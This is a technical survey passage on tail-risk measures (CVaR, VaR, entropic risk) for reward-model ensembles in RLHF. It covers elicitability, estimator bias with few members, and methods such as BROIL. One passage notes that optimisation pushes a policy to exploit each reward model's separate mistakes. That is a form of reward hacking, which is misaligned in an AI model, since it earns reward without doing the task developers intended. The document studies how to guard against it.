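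Expectiles also lack comonotonic additivity. Two policies are comonotonic if no switch between reward functions raises the value of one and lowers the value of the other. Neither policy then hedges the other, so a blend of them should get no credit for diversification. Suppose that under three equally likely reward functions, policy A is worth 0, 0 and 10 and policy B is worth 0, 10 and 10. At τ = 0.1 their expectiles are 0.53 and 1.82, which average 1.17. An even blend is worth 0, 5 and 10, and its expectile is 1.36. CVaR gives the blend exactly the average of the two policies' scores at every tail level. Emmer and colleagues warn that expectiles can miss concentrations of risk for this reason, and they still judge CVaR the best of the measures they compare for practical use.

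Entropic risk, as a transformed mean, is elicitable too. Besides the squared difference between exponentials, a developer can use the loss

exp((x − y)/β) − (x − y)/β − 1.

The expected loss has slope (exp(x/β) · E[exp(−Y/β)] − 1)/β, which is zero only when x is the entropic risk. This loss depends only on the difference between x and y, so adding a constant to the rewards for a prompt changes nothing, which is an advantage over the joint losses for VaR and CVaR.

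Entropic risk, however, depends on the units of reward. Doubling all five example values raises their entropic risk at β = 2 from 2.80 to only 3.18, whereas a coherent measure would give 5.60. A value of β that suits one ensemble may therefore be far too cautious for another whose rewards are more widely spread. Entropic risk also has no fixed tail fraction, and it is minus infinity if the lower tail is so heavy that exp(−Y/β) has no finite mean.

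### Where an ensemble needs a loss at all

A developer who has five member values for a policy can compute their CVaR by sorting and averaging. This calculation does not require elicitability. Sampling error and the bias of the plug-in estimate determine how far the result differs from the CVaR of a larger population of reward functions.

The choice of loss matters when a network has to predict the tail for policies or responses that the ensemble members have not scored, and even then only in some designs. If the developer computes the CVaR from every member's score on each training example, the network can learn to predict it with squared error. If the network is instead trained on one member's score at a time, squared error makes it predict the mean, so it needs the pinball loss to predict VaR or a joint loss to predict VaR and CVaR together.

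*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses the pinball loss in this second way, but with human and AI ratings instead of ensemble members. For each attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, a set of linear layers on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter language model predicts evenly spaced quantiles of the rating. A second small network, trained on preference data, weights the attributes based on the prompt. The final quantile at each level is the weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles at that level.

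On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, this model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts single numbers and 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. RewardBench uses only one score per response, so the result does not show that the low quantiles are accurate. They may not be, because adding the attributes' quantiles gives the quantile of the sum only if the attributes rise and fall together. When a response's helpfulness rises with its risk, the summed quantiles will exaggerate the tail.

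Dorka then trained a policy on the average of −exp(−λr) over the predicted distribution, which ranks responses exactly as entropic risk with β = 1/λ does. The policy produced fewer extremely bad responses than one trained on the mean. Dorka states that the distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that remains however much one learns. A reward-model ensemble is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the reward. A low quantile of Dorka's model is thus a rating that a dissatisfied judge might give, rather than the output of a possible true reward function.

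The wrong loss also does damage in tuning, though less obviously. Suppose a developer chooses the number of ensemble members, or the data resampling method, by minimising the squared difference between the stated CVaR and values from held-out members. For the five example values, the expected squared error of stating x is 8 + (x − 5)². This is 21.4 for the correct CVaR at α = 0.3 but only 8 for the mean, so the procedure favours the least cautious setting. Ranking two rival ensembles by squared error has the same bias. A joint loss avoids this problem, provided that the developer has a VaR as well as a CVaR for both ensembles and that their rewards are on the same scale.

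### Does validation need elicitability?

Banks backtest their risk forecasts by comparing them with what later happened. When Gneiting showed that CVaR is not elicitable, some people concluded that nobody could backtest it. Acerbi and Székely disputed this in 2014. According to Emmer and colleagues, they argued that elicitability is irrelevant to backtesting and matters only for comparing the performance of different estimation methods.

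Fissler and colleagues accept that testing whether a forecast is correct does not require elicitability, but they object to relying on such tests. A passed test means only that the data did not refute the forecast, so a regulator cannot learn from it whether a better method was available. In their simulation, the average return changes daily. One method uses each day's average, while the other always uses the overall distribution. Both describe the returns correctly given the information they use, but the second is much less informative. Over 250 simulated days, the second method still tended to pass the traditional tests. An ensemble that assigned every policy the same wide tail could fail in a similar way, because its forecasts might be right on average but useless for choosing between policies.

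Fissler and Hoga (2022) explain in *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* that tests of correctness need identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if some function of the forecast and the outcome averages to zero when the forecast is correct and only then. The earlier counterexample shows that CVaR alone is not identifiable. If the function averages to zero for a forecast of 0 under each of the two distributions, it also does so under their mixture, whose CVaR is −1. The pair of VaR, v, and CVaR, e, is identifiable for continuous distributions. Outcomes should fall at or below v with probability α, and the average of y/α, with outcomes above v counted as zero, should equal e. Acerbi and Székely are therefore right that elicitability is not the relevant condition for validation, but a developer validating a CVaR forecast still needs a VaR forecast with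 it.

Emmer and colleagues suggest approximating CVaR by the average of four quantiles and testing each one as a VaR. In the reward convention, the levels are α, 0.75α, 0.5α and 0.25α. For a standard normal distribution at α = 0.1, this average is −1.58, well above the true CVaR of −1.75, because each quantile is the upper end of the slice of the tail it represents. They add that inspectors should look at the most extreme outcomes by hand, and concede that validating CVaR takes more data than validating VaR to the same certainty.

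The two sides agree that ranking requires elicitability, so they disagree mainly about which test a regulator should run. A developer choosing between two ways of building an ensemble has to rank them. To decide whether a stated tail value can serve as a safety limit, the developer has to check whether the value is correct. Both tasks require outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

### Which outcomes could score a tail forecast

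A bank observes a new return every day, but nobody observes the corresponding outcome for a reward ensemble, which is the policy's value under the true reward function.

Held-out ensemble members are the easiest substitute for the true reward. A developer could train ten reward models, forecast the tail from five of them and compute the joint loss on the other five. A low loss shows that five members describe the spread that the training procedure produces, but not how far that spread is from the true reward, because an error shared by all ten does not affect the comparison.

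Human judgements come from outside the ensemble, but most are choices between two responses, not values on the reward scale. A single choice also reveals little about the tail. Suppose two reward models both give response A a 70% chance of winning, while in another ensemble the chances are 50% and 90%. Each ensemble predicts 70% on average, so one annotator's choice cannot distinguish them, however different their tails are. Two annotators' choices on the same pair of responses carry some information, because the chance that both prefer A is 49% under the first ensemble and 53% under the second. Even this small difference is ambiguous, because annotators with different tastes could produce it even if the reward were known perfectly. Numerical ratings like those Dorka uses remove the problem of scale, but they too vary between raters for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the reward function.

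The main difficulty is that a task has only one true reward function. A VaR forecast at α = 0.1 is correct if the true value falls below it in one case out of ten, and a single task provides one case. Testing a thousand policies on that task does not provide a thousand independent cases, because the same reward function determines all their values. If that function is unfavourable, similar policies will fall below their stated VaR together. A gold reward model has the same limitation, because it provides numerical outcomes but is still only one reward function.

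Simulation can get around this problem. A researcher can draw many artificial reward functions, generate preference data from each, train a separate ensemble on each dataset and compare every tail forecast with the reward function behind it. The results then apply to the population of reward functions the researcher chose, and each case requires training a whole ensemble. If an ensemble method's policies fall below the stated VaR 20% of the time, twice as often as intended, about one in five studies with 20 cases would still show two or fewer such shortfalls. CVaR forecasts are even harder to check, because nearly all the evidence about how bad the tail is comes from the few outcomes in it.

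## Bias and variance of tail estimates from a few reward models

Outcomes that could test a tail forecast are so scarce that a developer usually has only the members' own values to go on. The obvious approach is the plug-in estimate, which treats the m observed values as if they were the whole distribution. The plug-in CVaR equals the worst-member score whenever α is at most 1/m, the weight of a single member, as it did for the values 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8 at every α up to 0.2. With five members, tightening α from 0.2 to 0.05 therefore doesn't change which policy the score favours.

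If the ensemble members are posterior draws, the developer wants the CVaR of the whole posterior. The plug-in estimate of this CVaR is biased in a predictable direction.

### Why the plug-in estimate is optimistic

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, define the plug-in estimate through the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For rewards it reads

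Ĉ = max over s of (1/m) · Σ g_s(J_i), with g_s(y) = s − max(0, s − y)/α.

If s were fixed in advance, the average of the g_s(J_i) would be an unbiased estimate of E[g_s(J)]. The formula instead picks the s that gives the highest average in the sample at hand. Let v be the true VaR. Since v is one of the available choices of s, every sample satisfies

Ĉ ≥ (1/m) · Σ g_v(J_i).

The expected value of the right-hand side is E[g_v(J)], which is the true CVaR, so taking expectations on both sides gives E[Ĉ] ≥ CVaR. More generally, the expected maximum of a sample average is at least the maximum of its expectation. E[Ĉ] is strictly greater than CVaR for any continuous distribution when α is below 1, because the maximizing s then varies between samples and often differs from v.

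The proof assumes only that each member has the right marginal distribution, not that the members are independent, so correlation between them cannot reverse the bias.

A similar argument shows that extra members help, because the plug-in estimate from m + 1 members is never higher than the average of the estimates from their subsets of size m. The average over all m + 1 members is the mean of the m + 1 averages that each leave out one member, and the maximum of a mean is at most the mean of the maxima. For example, with the values 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8 at α = 0.2, the full estimate is 0. The leave-one-out estimates are 4 (without the lowest member) and four zeros, which average 0.8.

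### The size of the bias for normal values

The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which depends on the distribution. For m independent normal values, the expected minimum is m times the integral of x · φ(x) · (1 − Φ(x))^(m−1), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general formula for any rank. Numerical integration gives the values in the table, which are in standard deviations from the mean.

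| Members | Plug-in CVaR, α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | Standard deviation of the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.75 |
| 5 | −1.16 | −1.16 | −1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | −1.27 | −1.54 | −1.54 | 0.59 |
| 20 | −1.33 | −1.64 | −1.87 | 0.53 |
| True CVaR | −1.40 | −1.75 | −2.06 | |

With five members, the estimate is too high on average by about a quarter of a standard deviation at α = 0.2 and by 0.9 standard deviations at α = 0.05. The error grows because the true tail value falls as α decreases, while the estimate stays the same.

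The estimate is too high on average, but it can be too low for an individual ensemble. The lowest of five normal values lies above the true 10% CVaR in 82% of ensembles, and the lowest of ten does so in 67%. A developer's estimate from one small ensemble is therefore probably optimistic, but not certainly.

### The spread of the estimate

The bias alone would be easy to correct, but the lowest of five values also varies a great deal from one ensemble to the next. In 90% of ensembles it falls between 2.32 and 0.12 standard deviations below the mean. With ten members, the range is 2.57 to 0.65 below. The root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and spread, is 0.89 standard deviations for the five-member estimate of the 10% CVaR and 0.45 for the same members' estimate of the mean.

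For large m there are simple formulas. The standard error of the mean is σ/√m. For VaR it is √(α(1 − α))/(f(v)√m), where f(v) is the density of the policy's value at the VaR. For CVaR, *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) derives a variance that depends only on how far outcomes lie beyond the VaR, which in the reward convention gives

sd(max(0, v − J))/(α√m).

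For m draws from a normal distribution, the standard errors of the mean, the α-quantile and CVaR at α = 0.1 are 1, 1.71 and 1.93 standard deviations divided by √m. At α = 0.05, the figures for the quantile and CVaR rise to 2.11 and 2.47. CVaR is noisy because only a fraction α of the draws contributes to it, and each is weighted by 1/α. To reduce the standard error to 0.2 standard deviations, a developer needs 25 draws for the mean and 93 for the 10% CVaR.

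These formulas are poor guides for ensembles of ordinary size. At m = 5 and α = 0.1, the last formula gives a standard deviation of 0.86, but the actual standard deviation of the lowest value is 0.67. The estimate varies less than the formula predicts because five draws contain, on average, only half a draw from the worst tenth. The estimate therefore reflects a less extreme part of the distribution, which makes it biased.

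A comparison between two policies can be more accurate than the estimate for either one, because the same members score both. If policy B is worth 0.3 more than policy A under every reward function, their worst scores among five members differ by exactly 0.3. If the two policies' values are unrelated across reward functions, the estimation errors don't cancel, and the difference between the worst scores has a standard deviation of 0.95. Small variations on one policy are probably closer to the first case, and policies that behave differently are probably closer to the second.

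### How many draws a guarantee requires

Standard errors describe typical samples from a distribution of known shape. A concentration bound instead limits the error with a stated probability for every distribution in a broad class. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, prove one that shows clearly where the draws go. They write for losses. For rewards that can never fall below a known floor a, it becomes the following. Let

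ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed distribution function understates the true one by no more than ε at any point. In the worst case, then, a share ε of probability that belongs at the very bottom is missing from the sample. Putting that share at the floor gives

CVaR_α ≥ (1 − ε/α) · Ĉ_(α−ε) + (ε/α) · a,

where Ĉ_(α−ε) is the plug-in CVaR at the smaller level α − ε. This holds when α exceeds ε. Otherwise the missing share could fill the whole tail, and the bound is just a. It carries information only if m is greater than ln(1/δ)/(2α²).

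At 95% confidence, ε is 0.55 for an ensemble of five reward models and 0.39 for one of ten, so neither ensemble gives any information about a tail of 20% or less.

| Tail level α | Draws before the CVaR bound rises above the floor | Draws before the lowest value bounds VaR from below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 59 |

The bound can still be loose once the number of draws passes the threshold. With 600 draws at α = 0.1, ε is 0.05, and half the weight in the bound is still at the floor. Reducing that share from half to a tenth takes about 15,000 draws. An older bound by Brown, which Pariente and Indelman restate, needs about 20,500 draws to limit the overstatement to a tenth of the range of possible rewards.

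The last column of the table comes from a simpler calculation. The lowest of m independent draws lies above the VaR only if every draw does, which has probability (1 − α)^m for any continuous distribution. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for α shows that we can say with 95% confidence only that the lowest of five members lies below the 45% quantile, which is close to the median. For ten members, it is the 26% quantile.

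No such shortcut exists for CVaR. Ten draws miss a reward function of probability 1% about 90% of the time, and that function could give the policy an arbitrarily low value. A lower bound on CVaR therefore requires either a floor on the reward or an assumption about how fast the tail thins out. Bradley–Terry scores have no floor. A developer can create one by clipping the scores, but the guarantee then covers only the clipped reward, which doesn't reflect how bad the worst failures are, and capturing that severity was the reason for preferring CVaR to VaR.

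Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, replace the floor with an assumption that the tail is no heavier than a Gaussian or exponential one. For small errors ε, their bounds require on the order of 1/ε² draws for both VaR and CVaR, but the constants depend on the density near the VaR, which a developer with five ensemble members does not know. Their CVaR bound limits only the chance of overestimating the loss, which for rewards means too much caution. It does not limit the chance of underestimating the loss, which is the dangerous error for a safety limit.

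Mhammedi and colleagues bound that error, and their rate is better than Brown's when the estimated loss is small. The error shrinks like 1/√(αm), which fits the intuition that only about αm draws inform the tail. Their constants are still too large for the bound to be useful with small ensembles. For a single fixed policy with losses between 0 and 1, ten draws and α = 0.1, one term of the bound is about 27.

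Bounds of this kind cover the worst case, so a smooth, light tail needs far fewer draws than they imply. All but the one by Mhammedi and colleagues also assume that the policy was fixed before anyone looked at its scores. *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* (Kondor, 2014) describes how optimising a portfolio on too few observations can make it look riskless.

### The chance that the true reward lies below every member

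The true value has exactly a 1-in-6 chance of lying below all five posterior draws. This holds for any shape of distribution, as long as there are no ties and the true reward function and the draws are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For m draws the chance is 1/(m + 1), which is 25% for three draws, 9% for ten and 5% for 19.

More generally, the true value falls below the k-th lowest member with probability k/(m + 1). The plug-in VaR is the member whose rank is αm, rounded up. With five members and α = 0.2, this is the lowest member, and the true value falls below it 17% of the time, slightly less than the intended 20%. At α = 0.05 the plug-in VaR is still the lowest member, so the rate stays at 17%, more than three times the stated level.

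Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, found this effect in financial data. They split 4,000 daily returns of the NASDAQ-100 share index into blocks of 50, estimated the 5% VaR from each block with the ordinary sample quantile, and counted how often returns in the next block fell below it. This happened on 6.9% of days. To check whether heavy tails or changing markets were responsible, they repeated the test 10,000 times with independent normal data, and the rate was still 6.7%. The rank formula explains nearly all of the excess over 5%. Their quantile lies 45% of the way from the third-lowest to the fourth-lowest of 50 values, so the formula gives a rate of 3.45/51, or 6.8%.

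The 1/(m + 1) rate is an average over many tasks and ensembles, so it doesn't describe the particular ensemble a developer has. In 5% of five-member ensembles, the lowest value is less than 0.12 standard deviations below the mean, and the chance that the truth lies below that value is at least 45%. The rate also doesn't measure how far below the lowest member the truth may lie. For normal values, the average gap is 0.63 standard deviations when the truth is below all five members. A heavier tail would widen this gap without changing the rate.

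Exchangeability is also a strong condition. It holds for draws from the correct posterior, given the data and a prior the developer accepts. It fails if the members share an error that the true reward function lacks.

### Entropic risk and mean minus variance

The entropic risk and the mean-minus-variance score use all the members, so a small m might affect their estimates less. Hahami and colleagues compare estimates of the two. The direct estimate of entropic risk replaces E[exp(−r/β)] with the average of exp(−r/β) over the members. Because the logarithm is concave, this estimate is too high on average, like the plug-in CVaR. They note that the bias grows with σ/β, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward.

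For normal rewards with σ = 1, the true entropic risk is −1/(2β) relative to the mean. With five members and mild caution (β = 2), the true value is −0.25 and the estimate averages about −0.19. The estimate from m members always lies between the lowest member's reward and β log m above it, so it is far too high under strong caution. At β = 0.25, the true value is −2, but the estimate's average is between −1.16 and −0.76. As β shrinks further, the true value falls without limit while the estimate approaches the lowest member's reward.

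Mean minus variance has no such bias if the variance is calculated by dividing by m − 1 rather than m, but it is noisy. For normal values, the sum of squared deviations divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, so the variance estimate has a relative standard error of √(2/(m − 1)). This is 100% for three members, 71% for five (the figure Hahami and colleagues quote) and 47% for ten. In 90% of five-member ensembles, the estimated variance is between 0.18 and 2.4 times the true variance. Heavy tails increase the error, and for five members it rises from 71% to 105% if the values follow a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom.

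At β = 0.25 the score therefore averages −2, the correct value, but its standard deviation is 1.48. Hahami and colleagues recommend this score as the default for small ensembles because skewness and higher features are even harder to estimate than variance. That is a fair reason to stop at the variance, but it doesn't make the variance estimate reliable. With a strong penalty, the developer mostly ranks policies by noise in σ̂².

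The objection that mean minus variance can fall below every member is right if the ensemble is the whole distribution. If the ensemble is a sample from a wider distribution, a good tail estimate should often fall below every member, since the true 10% CVaR does so in 82% of five-member ensembles. The concern for a developer is that the size of the gap depends on λ, the units of reward and a very noisy variance estimate.

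### Cheaper draws and closed-form posteriors

The most direct fix is to use more draws. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of the 10% CVaR is 0.06 standard deviations and the bias is negligible. Nobody trains 1,000 separate reward models, but several methods that need less compute produce approximate draws. *RewardUQ* compares four of the available approaches.

One approach is to train many small networks, or heads, on the output of a single frozen language model, with a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting point so that the heads stay different. This assumes that all the uncertainty lies in the heads and none in the features they read, and the strength of the penalty partly determines the spread of their scores. Another approach gives each member its own low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights in every layer. This lets the features vary too, but every member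 still needs training. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the final features at each evaluation, so one trained model can supply as many draws as the developer likes. The dropout rate influences how much the draws differ, and this variation is not guaranteed to match the uncertainty in the preference data.

The fourth method removes sampling error altogether. It places a Gaussian prior on the weights θ of a linear head, so that the reward is θᵀz for a response with features z. A Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the peak of the posterior, gives θ a mean θ̂ and a covariance H⁻¹. Let d be the difference between the average features of a policy's responses and those of the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The policy's gain in value is then Gaussian as well, and its 10% CVaR is

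θ̂ᵀd − 1.75 · √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

The formula uses no draws, so it gives different answers for α = 0.2 and α = 0.05. Taking the difference also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards.

This approach assumes fixed features, a linear reward, a Gaussian posterior and a prior of the right width. The prior's width matters most where the tail does, in directions that the preference pairs never varied. If training moves the policy in such a direction d, the data provide no information about the change in reward, and its standard deviation is the length of d divided by √λ, where λ is here the precision of the prior. Halving λ therefore widens the tail by 41%. Developers often set λ as a regularisation strength, for reasons unrelated to tail risk.

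Common shortcuts also affect the scale of the standard deviation. In the exact formula for H, each preference pair has a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first response. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping these weights to save computation. Since p(1 − p) is never above 1/4, dropping them gives the data at least four times their correct weight, which at least halves the standard deviation where the data dominate H. The method then multiplies the standard deviation by a scaling factor to form its bounds. Such a model can still rank responses by uncertainty, but the α in its CVaR no longer has its literal meaning.

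In the comparison, the linear head scored best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 preference pairs. Both methods depend on frozen features and did much better with features from a language model that its developers had already tuned for reward modelling. For the two model sizes that the paper examines closely, the stated bounds on preference probabilities had a calibration error below 0.01. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the error counts only lower bounds that are too high and upper bounds that are too low, so an interval too wide to be useful would have zero error. The test also uses ordinary benchmark comparisons, while a cautious score has to work on the unusual responses that optimisation finds.

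### Assumed tails and confidence limits

If the developer cannot add more reward models, they can assume a shape for the distribution and fit it to the scores they have. A Gaussian estimate of the 10% CVaR is the mean minus 1.755 times the sample standard deviation. With five members, its bias is 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 for the worst-member score. The total error falls much less, from 0.89 to 0.75, because the estimates of the mean and standard deviation are noisy.

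The shape of the distribution matters little at moderate tail levels if the tails are symmetric and the standard deviation is right. A Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom has a 10% CVaR 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, almost the same as a Gaussian. At α = 0.01 the gap is larger, with 3.69 for the Student-t and 2.67 for the Gaussian. Skewed distributions are a bigger problem. If 5% of the posterior consists of reward functions under which the policy is a disaster, five independent draws miss all of them 77% of the time, and then neither the fitted Gaussian nor the lowest ensemble member reflects the disaster.

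Better estimators exist for heavy tails, but all of them need data in the tail. Troop and Godin (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a family used for extreme values, to the observations beyond a threshold. Their bias correction allows a lower threshold and so uses more of the sample, but with five reward models there may be only one value beyond the threshold, or none. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) splits the sample into blocks, computes the plug-in estimate in each, and truncates the full-sample estimate if it lies outside the middle of the block estimates. This guards against occasional extreme estimates, but it also makes sense only with many draws. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) shows that the usual estimates understate risk in small heavy-tailed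 samples, and that CVaR needs a larger correction than VaR.

Pitera and Schmidt take a different route and change what the estimate should achieve. They ask that a new outcome fall below the stated VaR with probability exactly α, after allowing for the error in the fitted mean and variance. For Gaussian data the answer is

x̄ + s · √((m + 1)/m) · t,

where x̄ and s are the sample mean and standard deviation and t is the α-quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. In their simulation with samples of 50, this estimate had a failure rate of 5.0% at the 5% level, against 5.7% for the uncorrected Gaussian formula. With only five members the correction is much larger. The uncorrected formula fails 15% of the time at a stated 10%, and 10% of the time at a stated 5%.

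A confidence limit is stricter still, because it has to lie below the true VaR in, say, 95% of ensembles, while the corrected estimate only has to be right on average. The table applies the options at α = 0.1 to the values 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8, which have mean 5 and sample standard deviation 3.162.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result | Assumption beyond independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in VaR and CVaR | lowest value | 0 | none, but the estimate ignores α below 0.2 |
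| Gaussian VaR | 5 − 1.282 × 3.162 | 0.95 | normal values, with s exactly right |
| Corrected VaR of Pitera and Schmidt | 5 − 1.680 × 3.162 | −0.31 | normal values |
| Gaussian CVaR | 5 − 1.755 × 3.162 | −0.55 | normal values, with s exactly right |
| 95% lower limit for VaR | 5 − 3.407 × 3.162 | −5.77 | normal values |

The point estimates differ by 1.5 points, and the confidence limit lies more than five points below the lowest of them. That gap reflects uncertainty about the tail, which only more draws or a stronger assumption can reduce. The limit is hardly usable for ranking policies, since it mostly favors those with a small sample standard deviation. It is better suited to a safety threshold because it accounts for estimation error. If a policy is acceptable only when its 10% VaR is above zero, these five members cannot establish that this policy is acceptable, although the uncorrected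 Gaussian estimate is above zero.

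## Taking the tail for each response or for the whole policy

The tail estimates so far start from m policy values, one for each reward model. Most language-model work takes the tail earlier, for each response. Coste and colleagues give each response the lowest score from their five reward models, then train the policy on that score or use it to pick the best of n responses. Under this response-level scoring, the policy's score is the average of these lowest scores over prompts. In policy-level scoring, the developer first averages each reward model's scores over prompts and responses, which gives J_i(π), and then takes the tail of the m averages.

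### Why the response-level score is never higher

The adversary behind CVaR may raise no member's weight by more than a factor of 1/α. Let r_i(x, y) be member i's score for response y to prompt x, and let q* be the reweighting that is worst for the policy as a whole. Then

CVaR_α(J) = Σ q*_i · J_i = E[Σ q*_i · r_i(x, y)] ≥ E[min over q of Σ q_i · r_i(x, y)].

The right-hand side is the average of the response-level CVaRs. It is lower because the adversary can choose a new reweighting for each response, whereas at the policy level it must use the same reweighting for all of them. The two scores are equal only if a single reweighting is worst for every response.

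The same argument covers the worst-member score and entropic risk, which also have adversaries. The conclusion also holds for mean minus variance, because the variance of an average is at most the average of the variances. VaR is the exception. If we treat the earlier policies A and B as responses to two prompts, each has a VaR of 10 at α = 0.3, but their average has a VaR of 0.

Two prompts and two members are enough to show the gap.

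| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Member 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower of the two | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The response-level worst case is −1 and the policy-level worst case is 0. The policy's value is not −1 under either reward model in the ensemble.

With many prompts, the gap can be much larger than the policy-level tail. If five members' scores for each response vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score averages 1.16 below their mean. The members' average scores over 10,000 prompts differ by only about 0.01.

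### Which question each score answers

The policy-level score measures how well the policy would do overall if one of the less favourable reward functions were the true one. This fits the posterior reading, in which a single true reward function applies to every prompt. The response-level score measures how bad each response might be if the true reward function could change from one response to the next. That is too pessimistic when there is one unknown reward function, but the score can still be appropriate if a good answer to one user doesn't make up for a harmful answer to another.

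The choice affects behaviour. Suppose a policy can give a safe response or a risky one on each of two prompts. Both reward models score the safe response 0. They score the risky response (3, −1) on the first prompt and (−1, 3) on the second. Response-level scoring picks the safe response both times. Policy-level scoring picks the risky one both times, because the policy then averages 1 under each reward model. But taking the risk on only one prompt gives averages of 1.5 and −0.5, which is worse than giving the safe response to both. Under policy-level scoring, a response can't be scored in isolation, because whether it is acceptable depends on what the policy does on other prompts.

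If the members are noisy measurements, response-level scoring has a further advantage. Suppose member 1 overrates the policy's responses by one point on half the prompts, member 2 does so on the other half, and both are otherwise exact. The lower score is correct on every prompt, while both policy averages are half a point too high. Optimisation tends to produce this pattern because it rewards the policy for finding each member's separate mistakes. Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward. With response-level scoring, that member can differ from one response to the next.

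### BROIL

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduces BROIL, a policy-level method for agents that learn from demonstrations. A demonstration shows what to do only in the states it visits, so the reward elsewhere remains uncertain. Earlier methods optimised for either the average or the worst case over the plausible reward functions, while BROIL can balance the two.

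It starts from a sample of N reward functions. When there are demonstrations, the sample comes from a posterior that treats the demonstrator as mostly but not perfectly rational. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(b · Q(s, a)), where Q is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and b, set to 10, expresses confidence in the demonstrator. A Markov chain then samples reward functions in proportion to how well they explain the demonstration. The objective, with w for the weight on the mean, is

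maximise w · E[J(π)] + (1 − w) · CVaR_α(J(π)).

At w = 1 this is ordinary optimisation of the mean reward, and at w = 0 only the tail counts.

If the agent knows how its actions change the state, the whole problem is a linear programme. Its main variables are the occupancies u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. A policy's value under reward function R_i is then the sum of u(s, a) · R_i(s, a), which is linear in u. The other variables are a threshold v and one shortfall z_i for each reward function. With equally weighted samples, the programme maximises

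w · (1/N) · Σ J_i + (1 − w) · (v − (1/(αN)) · Σ z_i)

under three sets of constraints:

- Each z_i is at least 0 and at least v − J_i, so at the optimum it equals max(0, v − J_i).
- For every state, the total occupancy equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow from other states.
- No occupancy is negative.

Dividing u(s, a) by the state's total occupancy gives the probability of each action. A grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

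In the first experiment, an agent maintains an ageing machine. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing costs little on average but has a heavy tail of possible costs that grows with the machine's age. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and computed CVaR over the worst 1%. With w = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With w = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest of four states and sometimes replaced them in the middle two. Intermediate weights greatly improved CVaR and only slightly reduced average return.

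The second experiment used one demonstration in a grid with white and red cells. The demonstrator stayed on white, but the demonstration didn't show how bad red was or what to do in the corner where a shortcut crossed it. With 2,000 posterior samples and a 5% tail, the policy optimised for the mean took the shortcut. A version of BROIL that measures return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red when w was small, and it beat a risk-neutral method and a worst-case method on average return and CVaR. The comparison used the posterior itself, with no separate true reward, so it shows that the optimisation works but doesn't test whether the posterior is right.

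These samples are far larger than a reward-model ensemble. With 2,000 draws, a 1% tail contains 20 and a 5% tail contains 100, so the optimism that comes from having few members is small. But sampling the posterior normally means solving the decision problem again for every proposed reward function, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for complex tasks.

### The policy-gradient version

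Javed and colleagues removed the need for a known environment and a finite list of states. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of trajectories.
2. Score every trajectory under every reward function and average, which gives an estimate of each J_i.
3. Try each J_i as the threshold v in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and keep the best one.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, giving reward function i the weight p_i · w, plus p_i · (1 − w)/α if J_i is at or below the threshold, where p_i is its probability.

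The policy thus trains on one combined reward, whose weights change as different reward functions enter the tail.

The samples in these experiments were much smaller. A pole-balancing task used seven equally likely reward functions and a 5% tail. A navigation task used five reward functions and a 4% tail, and the worst function had a probability of 5%. In both tasks, the tail is no larger than the worst function's probability, so CVaR equals the worst case. The update rule also misweights such small samples. In the pole task, it gives the worst function a tail weight of (1/7)/0.05 = 2.9, while the exact CVaR gradient gives it a weight of 1, so training is more cautious than the stated w implies. The discrepancy disappears when the tail contains many draws.

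For tasks with human input, Javed and colleagues ran a Markov chain for 20,000 steps and kept 20 reward functions. In one task, a simulated robot had to learn from three pairwise preferences to collect trash and stay out of a grey border. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the border. A method that optimised the mean of the posterior collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there, and the best of the other methods collected 3.4 pieces. Under the mean reward, collecting trash and merely staying in the white area earned about the same credit. But many sampled reward functions penalised merely staying in the white area, so a cautious policy could not rely on doing that.

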